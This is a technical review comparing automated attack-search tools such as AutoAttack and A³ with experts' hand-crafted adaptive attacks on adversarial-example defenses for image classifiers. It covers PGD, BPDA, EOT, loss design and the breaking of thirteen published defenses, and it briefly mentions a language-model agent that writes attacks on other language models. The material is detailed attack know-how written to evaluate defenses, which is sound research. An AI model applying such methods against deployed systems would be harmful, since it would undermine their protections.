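# Automated attack search and hand-crafted adaptive attacks on the same adversarial defenses

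## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the two ways of testing a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, an attacker might change the pixel values in a photograph of a horse by amounts that are hard to see, so that a network that had labeled it correctly now labels it a frog. A defense is any change to the model or its training that aims to prevent this. Some defenses train the network on adversarial examples, some clean the image before it reaches the network, and others add randomness or reject images that look suspicious.

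Nobody can prove how well most defenses work, so researchers attack them and count how many test images the model still gets right. The attack can come from an automated tool that anyone can run on a new model, or from an expert who reads the defense's paper and code, guesses why existing attacks fail on it, and designs a new one. An "adaptive attack" is one designed or adjusted for a particular defense, and some tools now automate part of the adjustment.

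### Distance, budget and what the attacker knows

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an image with correct label $y$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq y .$$

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the same definition but allows any distance measure in place of the norm. The attacks here are untargeted, so any wrong label counts. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

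The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, and the norm is how that change is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the three common choices of norm: $\ell_0$ is the number of pixels that change, $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. Most measurements in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color images in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and is represented by 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1.

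For CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set for its public leaderboard. The $\ell_\infty$ budget lets each of an image's 3,072 numbers move by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ budget is shared across all the numbers, so an attacker can move one number by half the range or every number by a little over 2 steps. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses all three budgets. Figures at different budgets or in different norms can't be compared, so two attacks have to be tested with the same budget and norm.

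The choice of 8/255 relies on the assumption that such a small change never alters what the picture shows, which is nearly true. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that had fooled their best model, made with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of the adversarial images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy would also level off near 90%. A classifier that labels images by what they show therefore can't get a perfect score at this budget. This matters less for comparing attacks, since an automated tool and an expert work within the same budget and such images count as successes for both.

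Almost all the results below are white-box, meaning the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defense. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its workings are public. A small part of the defense may stay secret, like a cipher's key. This can include random values the model draws afresh for each input, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

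### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. It is hard to compute because it depends on all of those perturbations. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact value for $\ell_p$ budgets is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method is efficient in general.

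An attack replaces the exact computation with a search for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search can mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack was too weak to find one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because it may count images that a better attack would break. If two valid attacks give 50% and 40% on the same model and the same images, the true value is at most 40%. An attack is valid if it stays within the budget and faces the complete defense.

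Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, image by image, that no allowed perturbation changes the label. On the RobustBench leaderboard, one small network has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%, so no stronger attack can lower that figure by more than 0.4 points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most defenses, the certified bound is either absent or far too low to be useful, so attacks are the only way to evaluate them.

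### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The default is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the update rule is

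$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big),$$

where $B$ is the set of images within ε of the original, $\Pi_B$ returns a point to that set, and α is the step size. In practice:

1. Start at a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
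3. Move every number by α in that direction.
4. Pull back to the edge any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and keep all numbers within the legal range of pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2, and check at the end whether the label is wrong.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. A pixel value that starts from its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit in four steps, but further steps help because the gradient changes direction as the image changes. They tested a network that they had trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD, a defense known as adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single large gradient step (the older "fast gradient sign" attack), 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under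 twenty, so the stronger attacks gave tighter upper bounds on the same network's robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This has held up well for adversarially trained networks. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and measured 44.04% robust accuracy on a model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The conjecture assumes that the gradient points in a useful direction, which is not true for many defenses.

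### When the gradient is no guide

A defense shows gradient masking if adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defenses whose design causes gradient masking, and developed techniques for attacking them that experts and tools have used since.

Suppose that a defense passes the image through a preprocessing step $g$ before classification, for example by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes and PGD stands still. Yet the output of $g$ looks much like its input, $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can therefore run the real $g$ when computing the model's answer and pretend, when computing the gradient, that $g$ did nothing:

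$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In general, the attacker replaces any non-differentiable step with a differentiable approximation, but only on the backward pass. This makes each PGD step slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack worked far worse on the defenses they tried, and on one it did not work at all.

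On the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A second entry added an operator called MeanSparse to that network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently making it the most robust model on the board. PGD variants with BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, leaving no evidence that MeanSparse had improved robustness.

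Randomized defenses call for a different repair. If the model applies a random transformation $t$ to each input, a gradient from one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation, EOT, averages over many draws:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation, originally to make physical 3D objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Each step averages $n$ gradients, whereas plain PGD computes one. Croce and Hein used $n = 20$ when they ran AutoAttack on randomized models.

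An attacker can also work without gradients. A score-based black-box attack submits altered images and uses the returned class scores to choose its next change. A decision-based attack sees only the final label. It typically moves along the boundary between two classes and needs many more queries. Both have less information than a white-box attack, so they should do worse than PGD. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking when they do better.

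A person or a program has to adapt these methods to each new defense by choosing the loss function, the substitute for any step that blocks gradients, and the number of random samples.

### Counting the worst case

Evaluators usually run several attacks, and the way they combine the results affects the robust accuracy they report. For example, a model might classify 850 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on 500 of those 850, which leaves 350 correct and a robust accuracy of 35%. Attack B fools it on 480, which leaves 370 correct, or 37%. Both attacks succeed on 430 of the same images, so an attacker who can try both on each image fools the model on 500 + 480 − 430 = 550. The model still classifies 300 correctly, so its robust accuracy against the two attacks together is 30%, compared with 35% against the stronger attack alone.

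Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gave the name attack bundling to the practice of counting an image as misclassified if any of several attacks fools the model on it. If each of $n$ attacks fools the model on a different one of $n$ images, the best single attack gives an error rate of $1/n$, while the bundle gives 100%. The gap is smaller in real cases. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein's four attacks left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% separately, and 29.35% together. With a randomized defense, an image that fools the model once may fail on the next try, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the adversarial example that does best on average over repeated calls to the model.

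AutoAttack's figure always combines the results of four attacks, which matters when comparing the tool with a human expert. If an expert's single attack only matches that figure, it is still at least as strong as each of the four on its own.

### Tool against expert

At first, experts tested defenses with hand-crafted attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them, mostly by writing a new loss function for each. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one leading conference, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Researchers proposing new defenses began running their own adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial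 Example Defenses*. AutoAttack also appeared in 2020, and in 2021 Yao and co-authors introduced A³, a tool that searches for a suitable attack on each defense. AutoAttack has since become routine. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a benchmark that is popular partly because its settings are fixed.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have sufficed for all of them. But Croce and Hein, writing the same year, thought the field suffered from the lack of a procedure that works reliably without retuning for every defense, and they set out to supply one. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test and said it was not the ultimate attack, a more modest claim than its later use might suggest. RobustBench's rules were more cautious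 still. They excluded models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimization loop on each input, on the grounds that no standardized attack could evaluate them reliably.

This report examines whether an automated tool or an expert gets the lower robust accuracy when both attack the same defense at the same budget, and why. Whichever gets the lower figure has found adversarial examples that the other missed. A tie is harder to interpret, because both may have missed the same examples.

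## How the automated tools choose their attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every defense. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that picks several attacks from a pool and orders them. A³ also builds a sequence, but it chooses the loss for each attack and may alter the model first. A tool that can adjust more for each defense comes closer to what an expert does, but it has to try more attacks.

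### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

Two of the four members are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which is PGD with an automatic step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a bad choice weakens the attack. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six variants of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

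The first member runs APGD on cross-entropy, which can fail because of the scale of the network's outputs. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct class gets a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and rounding in the computer makes it exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large number has this effect without changing a single label. The second member therefore uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, a loss that Croce and Hein designed:

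$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}},$$

where $z_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct class's logit, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any other class, and $z_{\text{first}}$ and $z_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the 5 belongs to the correct class. The loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the model multiplies every logit by 1,000, the loss is −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit makes no difference either. The loss turns positive once the model's answer is wrong.

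AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, with a slightly different denominator. It runs APGD once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On one model whose cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, and APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 41.16%.

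The third member, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also targets nine classes. It searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based black-box attack. It changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it needs no gradients, it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

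Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one model. Across 49 models without random components, the targeted DLR attack was always within 12 points of the best of the four. The others fell behind the best by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

A separate version of AutoAttack handles randomized models. It applies EOT at each APGD step, uses untargeted losses and drops FAB, because FAB returns images that lie almost on the decision boundary, where a small variation in the model can make the attack fail. Square Attack gets 1,000 iterations and accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes. However, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation, which is unreliable when the output varies, so they changed how the tool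 selects its examples.

Nothing in AutoAttack depends on the defense except the choice between these two versions. It cannot replace a non-differentiable step, so a user has to add BPDA by hand.

### Composite Adversarial Attacks: searching for a sequence

AutoAttack runs its attacks separately and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Mao and colleagues chained attacks, so that each one starts from the image the previous one produced. An early attack can bring the image close to a decision boundary, so a later attack has less far to go. After each attack, the tool brings the total change to the image back within the budget.

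For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the pool holds six attacks and an "identity" option that does nothing. At each position in the sequence, the search picks one of these seven options, one of eight magnitudes and one of eight step counts. That makes 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 combinations per position, and about 90 million possible sequences of three.

Mao and colleagues searched this space with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It starts from 20 random sequences. In each of 40 generations, it produces ten new ones by recombining and mutating existing ones, then keeps the best, so it tries about 420 sequences in total. A sequence scores higher if it fools more images and uses fewer gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues ran the search on 4,000 training images, then evaluated the best sequence on the 10,000 test images.

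The search used one adversarially trained network. The best attack it found runs two rounds of a PGD variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn, then 125 steps of PGD with a margin loss (the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes). This attack needed 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack. On that network and six others, accuracy under this attack was 0.07 to 0.68 points lower than under AutoAttack. On two ImageNet networks, it was about 2 points lower.

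Little of this gain came from adapting to each defense. When Mao and colleagues ran a new search for every network, robust accuracy fell by another 0.1 percentage points on average. Chaining the attacks contributed somewhat more. On the network used for the search, robust accuracy was 49.58% under a set of separate attacks and 49.18% under the chained sequence, with the same computational complexity of 800.

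NSGA-II found the strongest attack sequence, which left 49.18% accuracy, compared with 50.02% for Bayesian optimization and 51.44% for reinforcement learning. The best of 100 random sequences left 52.09%, slightly worse than plain PGD with restarts. But NSGA-II ran for three GPU-days and random search for eight hours, so part of the gap between them is due to the longer search. The search space also contains many ineffective sequences. For example, a sequence performs poorly if no attack in it reaches its maximum magnitude, so *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022), a later tool that adds local search to NSGA-II, starts with every attack at its maximum.

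Both tools search only over which attacks to run and how intensively to run them. They don't change the defended model or the loss function each attack uses.

### The attacks A³ can build

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) looked for recurring parts in attacks that experts had written. They expressed these parts as a grammar, a set of rules for building an attack from smaller pieces.

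| Choice | Options in A³ |
|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM, PGD, APGD, DeepFool, C&W, FAB, Square Attack, NES |
| Settings | For example 20–200 steps for PGD, 20–500 for APGD, 1,000–8,000 queries for Square Attack |
| Randomness | Random starting point, repeated runs, averaging over up to 40 draws (EOT) for PGD and APGD |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, hinge, L1, DLR, logit matching |
| Aim of the loss | Any wrong class, a chosen class, or the difference between the two losses |
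| Input to the loss | Logits or probabilities |
| Change to the model | Remove a layer, or replace its backward pass with one of three stand-ins |

FGSM is an older attack that takes a single step. DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack) search for small perturbations, and NES estimates a gradient from many queries. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept weak attacks in the pool because they may evade a detector that a strong attack would trigger. The hinge loss measures the gap between the scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class, while the L1 loss only lowers the correct class's score. Logit matching moves the image's logits toward those of an ordinary image from another class. Some combinations make little sense, such as DLR on probabilities, and the search has to rule them out.

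A³ can also run attacks in sequence. Unlike in Mao and colleagues' tool, each attack runs independently on the original image, and A³ keeps the first adversarial example that any of them finds. AutoAttack's ensemble is one sequence of this kind.

Unlike the other tools, A³ can build a surrogate before attacking (last row of the table). A surrogate is a changed copy of the model that is easier to attack. To make one, A³ can remove any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions. It can also apply BPDA with one of three stand-ins for the backward pass: the identity function, a 1×1 convolution, or two convolutional layers with a nonlinearity in between. It trains the two convolutional stand-ins to imitate the original step. A³ uses the surrogate only to generate candidate images, and each candidate counts only if it also fools the real model.

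The best stand-in depends on the defense. Against a defense that encodes pixel values nonlinearly, 50 iterations of APGD reduced robust accuracy to 18.5% with the identity as the stand-in, 8.9% with the single convolution and 3.7% with the two layers. Against defenses that compress the image as a JPEG, the identity worked best. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which can occur when stand-ins are trained on limited data.

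### How A³ searches

The search has the following steps:

1. Run APGD with cross-entropy against the model, first trying BPDA at every possible place and then removing each removable layer. Keep the version of the model on which the attack does best.
2. Draw 100 test images. Propose 64 attacks one after another, and score each by the share of these images it fools. A small term based on cross-entropy breaks ties.
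3. Keep the best 16 attacks and test them on 200 images. Keep the best four of those and test them on 400 images, then keep the winner.
4. Run the winner on the whole test set and set aside the images it fools. Return to step 2 with the remaining images, until there are three attacks.

The 64 proposals come from a Tree of Parzen Estimators, a standard method for tuning settings. It divides the trials so far into good and bad ones, estimates how the settings are distributed in each group, and proposes settings that are common among the good trials and rare among the bad. In one run of 100 trials on an adversarially trained network, the estimator proposed APGD 18 times but NES, which often ran out of time, only seven times.

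Step 3 is successive halving. Each round keeps a quarter of the attacks and doubles the number of images, so it takes half as much compute as the round before. Most of the 64 attacks never run on more than 100 images.

Step 4 is greedy because the second attack has to work only on images that the first one missed, and the tool never checks whether a different first attack would have made a better pair. Step 1 has a similar weakness because it picks the surrogate using one attack with one loss, then keeps that surrogate for the rest of the search. The search can therefore miss a change to the model that helps only in combination with some other loss.

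### What the search costs

A³ gives every attack a time limit per image, between 0.5 and 3 seconds in most of Yao and colleagues' experiments. Take one attack running on one image for the full time limit as the unit of cost. Finding one attack then costs at most 64 × 100 = 6,400 units for the first trials, 16 × 200 = 3,200 for the next round and 4 × 400 = 1,600 for the last. Yao and colleagues bound the whole series by twice its first term, so for $m = 3$ attacks, $n = 100$ images and $k = 64$ trials the search costs at most

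$$2 \cdot m \cdot n \cdot k = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 100 \cdot 64 = 38{,}400$$

units. Running three attacks on 10,000 test images costs at most 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 units. The search can therefore take up to 1.28 times as long as the attack it finds, a ratio that Yao and colleagues round up to 4/3. Choosing the surrogate adds little, because it uses a fast attack. The bound on the search doesn't shrink with the test set, though. With only 1,000 images, the search could cost almost 13 times as much as the attack itself.

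When A³'s attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's, they typically ran twice as fast, not counting the time A³ spent searching for them. On one of the strongest RobustBench models, AutoAttack took 818 minutes. A³'s attack took 226 minutes, but finding it took another 761, so the search saves time only if someone reuses the attack.

A person has to choose the time limit, and an attack that exceeds it gets the worst possible score, even if it would have succeeded. On one defense, raising the limit from 1 second to 30 seconds let A³ find an attack based on NES, and robust accuracy fell from 63.56% to 17.70%. That search and attack together took 3,828 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack.

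### Which parts of the search matter

Across 24 defenses, A³ measured robust accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points lower than AutoAttack did on ten and similar to AutoAttack's on the other fourteen. Yao and colleagues had added BPDA to AutoAttack, so non-differentiable steps alone don't explain the gap. They then measured how much individual parts of A³ contributed on nine defenses, at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

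Tuning the settings made the largest difference. Yao and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W with the default settings of public software libraries, then compared the best of the four with the best attack A³ found by tuning the same four. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.5 points across nine defenses, with a drop of 17.7 points on one and less than half a point on three. On seven of the nine, the best tuned attack was plain PGD, usually with more and larger steps than the default. Much of what A³ adds on these defenses is therefore what Yao and colleagues call tedious trial and error, which a patient person could also do.

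Searching over more losses gained 3.0 points on average compared with a search limited to untargeted cross-entropy and L1 losses on logits. Across all 24 defenses, the attacks that A³ found used hinge and DLR losses more often than cross-entropy, the usual default.

The search method mattered less than the set of attacks it could search. With 100 trials each, the Parzen estimator beat random search by 1.3 points on average, though by 8.0 on one defense, and Yao and colleagues call random search competitive. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, random search did almost 3 points worse than the genetic algorithm. Besides the unequal effort in that experiment, one likely reason for the difference is that A³'s attacks always have the full budget available, so random search can't waste trials on attacks too small to work.

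The result also depends fairly little on the size of the search. Averaged over eight of the nine defenses, AutoAttack left 12.87% robust accuracy and A³ left 9.96%. When Yao and colleagues made the search space four times larger by adding useless attacks and losses, A³'s average rose to 10.30%, and increasing the trials from 64 to 96 brought it back to 9.97%. Starting with 50 images rather than 100 gave 10.12%. They explain this by saying that most defenses need fewer than three attacks, so the result is good as long as one of the three is strong.

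### What the search cannot do

A³ works from the model's implementation, which consists of its layers, its weights and the computation they carry out. It has no access to the training data, the training procedure or the paper that describes the defense. An expert can read the paper to learn what the training was meant to achieve, then write a loss that works against that specific goal. A³ can only test the losses it already has to find which works.

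A³ is also at a disadvantage against defenses that use a detector, because none of its attacks takes the detector into account while changing an image. Its score counts only images that the detector accepts, so A³ can evade the detector only by picking an attack that happens to avoid detection.

A³ also can't invent a component. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect experts to keep designing new attacks and adding their components to the search space. Many of the current components came from experts' attacks on defenses of the same kind. Layer removal, for example, comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who used nine different objective functions to break the thirteen defenses they studied. When A³ matches an expert on one of these defenses, it is partly reusing what experts had already discovered, so the match is weaker evidence of how the tool would do on a defense built on a new idea.

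Yao and colleagues ran a small test of this. Experts had used NES to reduce one defense's robust accuracy to 0.16%, so they removed NES from the search space and reran A³. It found an attack based on Square Attack that left 2.31% accuracy, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack. The remaining components nearly made up for the loss of NES, but Square Attack also works without the model's gradients, so the search space still contained a similar attack.

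### Later tools

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, kept one attack and one loss and made the attack faster. An existing method starts each run by moving the image in a random direction that raises some class scores and lowers others. Liu and colleagues tested 11 defenses and found that, for each model, successful attacks tended to start in particular directions. Their tool uses random directions in the first run, records which ones worked, and biases later runs toward them. Before each run, it also ranks the images by loss and stops attacking the hardest ones, increasing the share it drops from zero to 97%. Dropped images still count as correctly classified, so the result remains a valid upper bound on accuracy under attack. On 47 models, the tool measured accuracy 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack did on average,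 with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. It adapts its starting points to the defense but does not search over attack components, so it cannot handle a defense that requires changing the loss or the model.

An attack with a stronger loss can work without any search. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a single fixed attack whose loss is the margin between class probabilities. The attack needs little enough computation to run on a million images. A³'s grammar had included essentially the same loss, a hinge loss on probabilities, since 2021.

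Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, raise up to eight losses at once. They optimize a small set of altered images together, so that each loss is high on at least one image in the set. Afterward the method examines which losses worked well together, and from this they built a cheaper attack with three. The optimizer is a fixed version of APGD, so the only component under study is the loss. Four of the eight losses came from earlier automated searches over formulas. One of them is

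$$\exp\big(-\max(\mathrm{softmax}(h + 2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5h)))\big),$$

where $h$ is the list of logits and softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. It is hard to imagine a person writing this down. A program can therefore produce a new component in the narrow sense of a new formula for the loss, which A³'s fixed list of five does not allow.

Two tools from 2026 apply component search outside image classification. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It chooses among five attacks, including versions of all those in AutoAttack, and tunes their settings. It begins with attacks that worked on similar tasks, whereas A³ starts from scratch on every defense, a limitation that Yao and colleagues left for future work. On a set of Atari games, the normalized drop in the agent's reward rose from 0.497 with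 the baseline to 1.034 with *WMAttack*. The search also sets the perturbation budget, so part of this gain may come from larger perturbations. *OASIS* (2026) uses NSGA-II to find a chain of attacks on text classifiers that return only a label. It searches once, on 100 examples and a local model, and then reuses the chain on other models and datasets, so it does not adapt to each target.

All of these searches choose from a list of attacks that people wrote. In *Claudini* (2026), a language-model agent instead writes new algorithms for attacking other language models.

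## How experts broke thirteen defenses in 2020, and which breaks can be compared

A³ takes layer removal and other ideas from the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues wrote by hand in 2020. The team picked thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, keeping only one when two relied on the same idea. They broke all thirteen, at least in part. The designers of twelve defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

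Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the adaptive attacks most designers had already run were too weak. They didn't need to drive accuracy to zero to show this, and on one slow defense they stopped early to save computing time. A more patient expert might therefore lower some of the accuracies they reported.

### From suspicion to attack

The procedure was roughly the same each time:

1. Read the paper for reasons why the defense might still be vulnerable, then read the source code, which may differ from the description.
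2. Turn the suspicions into hypotheses and test them with quick experiments, such as running a standard attack for more steps.
3. Write a loss that rises only when the attack gets stronger.
4. Choose a method for optimizing the loss, starting with plain gradient steps.
5. Work out why the attack still fails on some images, and return to an earlier step.

Many of the original evaluations had gone wrong at step 3. Suppose the correct class has a score of 5 and two wrong classes have scores of 4 and 0. A loss that adds up the wrong classes' scores rises by 3 if the lower score goes from 0 to 3, but the model's answer stays the same. Raising the other score from 4 to 5.1 would change the answer but add only 1.1 to the loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can fail, because it maximizes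 the wrong quantity.

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) recorded every keystroke of an attack on another defense, which plants a backdoor in the network during training so that a certain pattern reliably causes a mistake. Ordinary attacks tend to find images that produce activations in the network similar to those of backdoored images, and a detector flags them. Carlini began with a loss equal to the cross-entropy minus λ times the detector's measure of suspicion. Carlini found by trial and error that λ = 5 was too small and 10 too large, so he used 8.

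Detectors are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The designers had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and Carlini's first loss, a weighted sum of two goals, lowered it to 0.46. But a weighted sum can use too much of the perturbation budget on one goal and leave too little for the other. Carlini therefore pursued one goal at each step. If the model was already wrong, the step lowered the suspicion. Otherwise, it raised the cross-entropy in a direction chosen to avoid raising suspicion. The AUC fell to 0.02, and the designers later amended the defense.

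All this took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and Carlini wrote that the attacks on the thirteen defenses had taken about as long. A³'s searches on versions of k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen, took 3 to 26 hours on a single graphics card. The tool therefore requires less of an expert's attention but doesn't necessarily save time.

The designers of the honeypot defense had tried the same weighted loss without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him. So an expert's advantage must involve more than thinking of the right loss. Some of it may come from choosing good settings, such as λ, or from implementing the attack without mistakes, and a program can help with both.

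### Six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues sorted what they had done into six themes, most of which appear in several attacks:

| Theme | What it means in practice | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defense | Compute gradients through every part, including preprocessing, or through something close to it | 7 |
| Target the important parts | Find the one or two components that decide the outcome and ignore the rest | 6 |
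| Adapt the objective | Aim at one wrong class at a time, or copy the internal features of an ordinary image | 6 |
| Use a consistent loss | Make sure that a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try other ways to optimize | Use more steps, more restarts or an attack that needs no gradients | 5 |
| Train against a strong attack | If the defense includes adversarial training, check that the training attack really works | 3 |

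Tramèr and colleagues put simplicity above all six themes. Where a defense's original paper included an adaptive attack, theirs was simpler. One detector's designers had attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, and when such an attack fails, it is hard to tell which term is at fault. The themes are not strict rules, though. EMPIR is a defense that takes a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it by attacking the average of the networks' outputs, even though they knew this loss was inconsistent.

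A³'s search covers part of what the table lists. It never checks whether a loss is consistent, but an attack with a misleading loss succeeds on fewer images, so A³ rejects that loss if it has a better one to try. A³ has more trouble finding the important parts of a defense. It can remove a layer and see whether the attack improves, but it can't single out one of several scores that a defense combines and write a new loss for it. The last theme in the table is mainly advice to defenders.

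### A simple case: Robust Sparse Fourier Transform

Robust Sparse Fourier Transform protects a classifier of MNIST images of handwritten digits against $\ell_0$ attacks, which may change only a few pixels, but each by any amount. The defense writes the image as a sum of wave patterns (a discrete cosine transform), keeps the $k$ strongest patterns and rebuilds an approximate image from them. It repeats this compression several times before the network classifies the result. The designers trained the network on images compressed in the same way, and they hoped the compression would remove the attacker's changes.

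The designers had tested the defense by making adversarial examples against a network $f$ alone and then passing them through the compression $p$. The network no longer misclassified them. But an attacker who knows about the compression would attack $f(p(x))$, which nobody had tried. Tramèr and colleagues also doubted the designers' claim of more than 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels, because earlier research had found that changing 25 is enough to make people change their answer.

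By the chain rule, the gradient for the complete defense is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(p(x)), y\big) = J_p(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = p(x)},$$

where $J_p$ is the matrix of derivatives of the compression step. The simplest form of BPDA replaces this matrix with the identity. Here no replacement was necessary, because every operation in the compression was already differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues only had to rewrite it in a software library that computes derivatives automatically.

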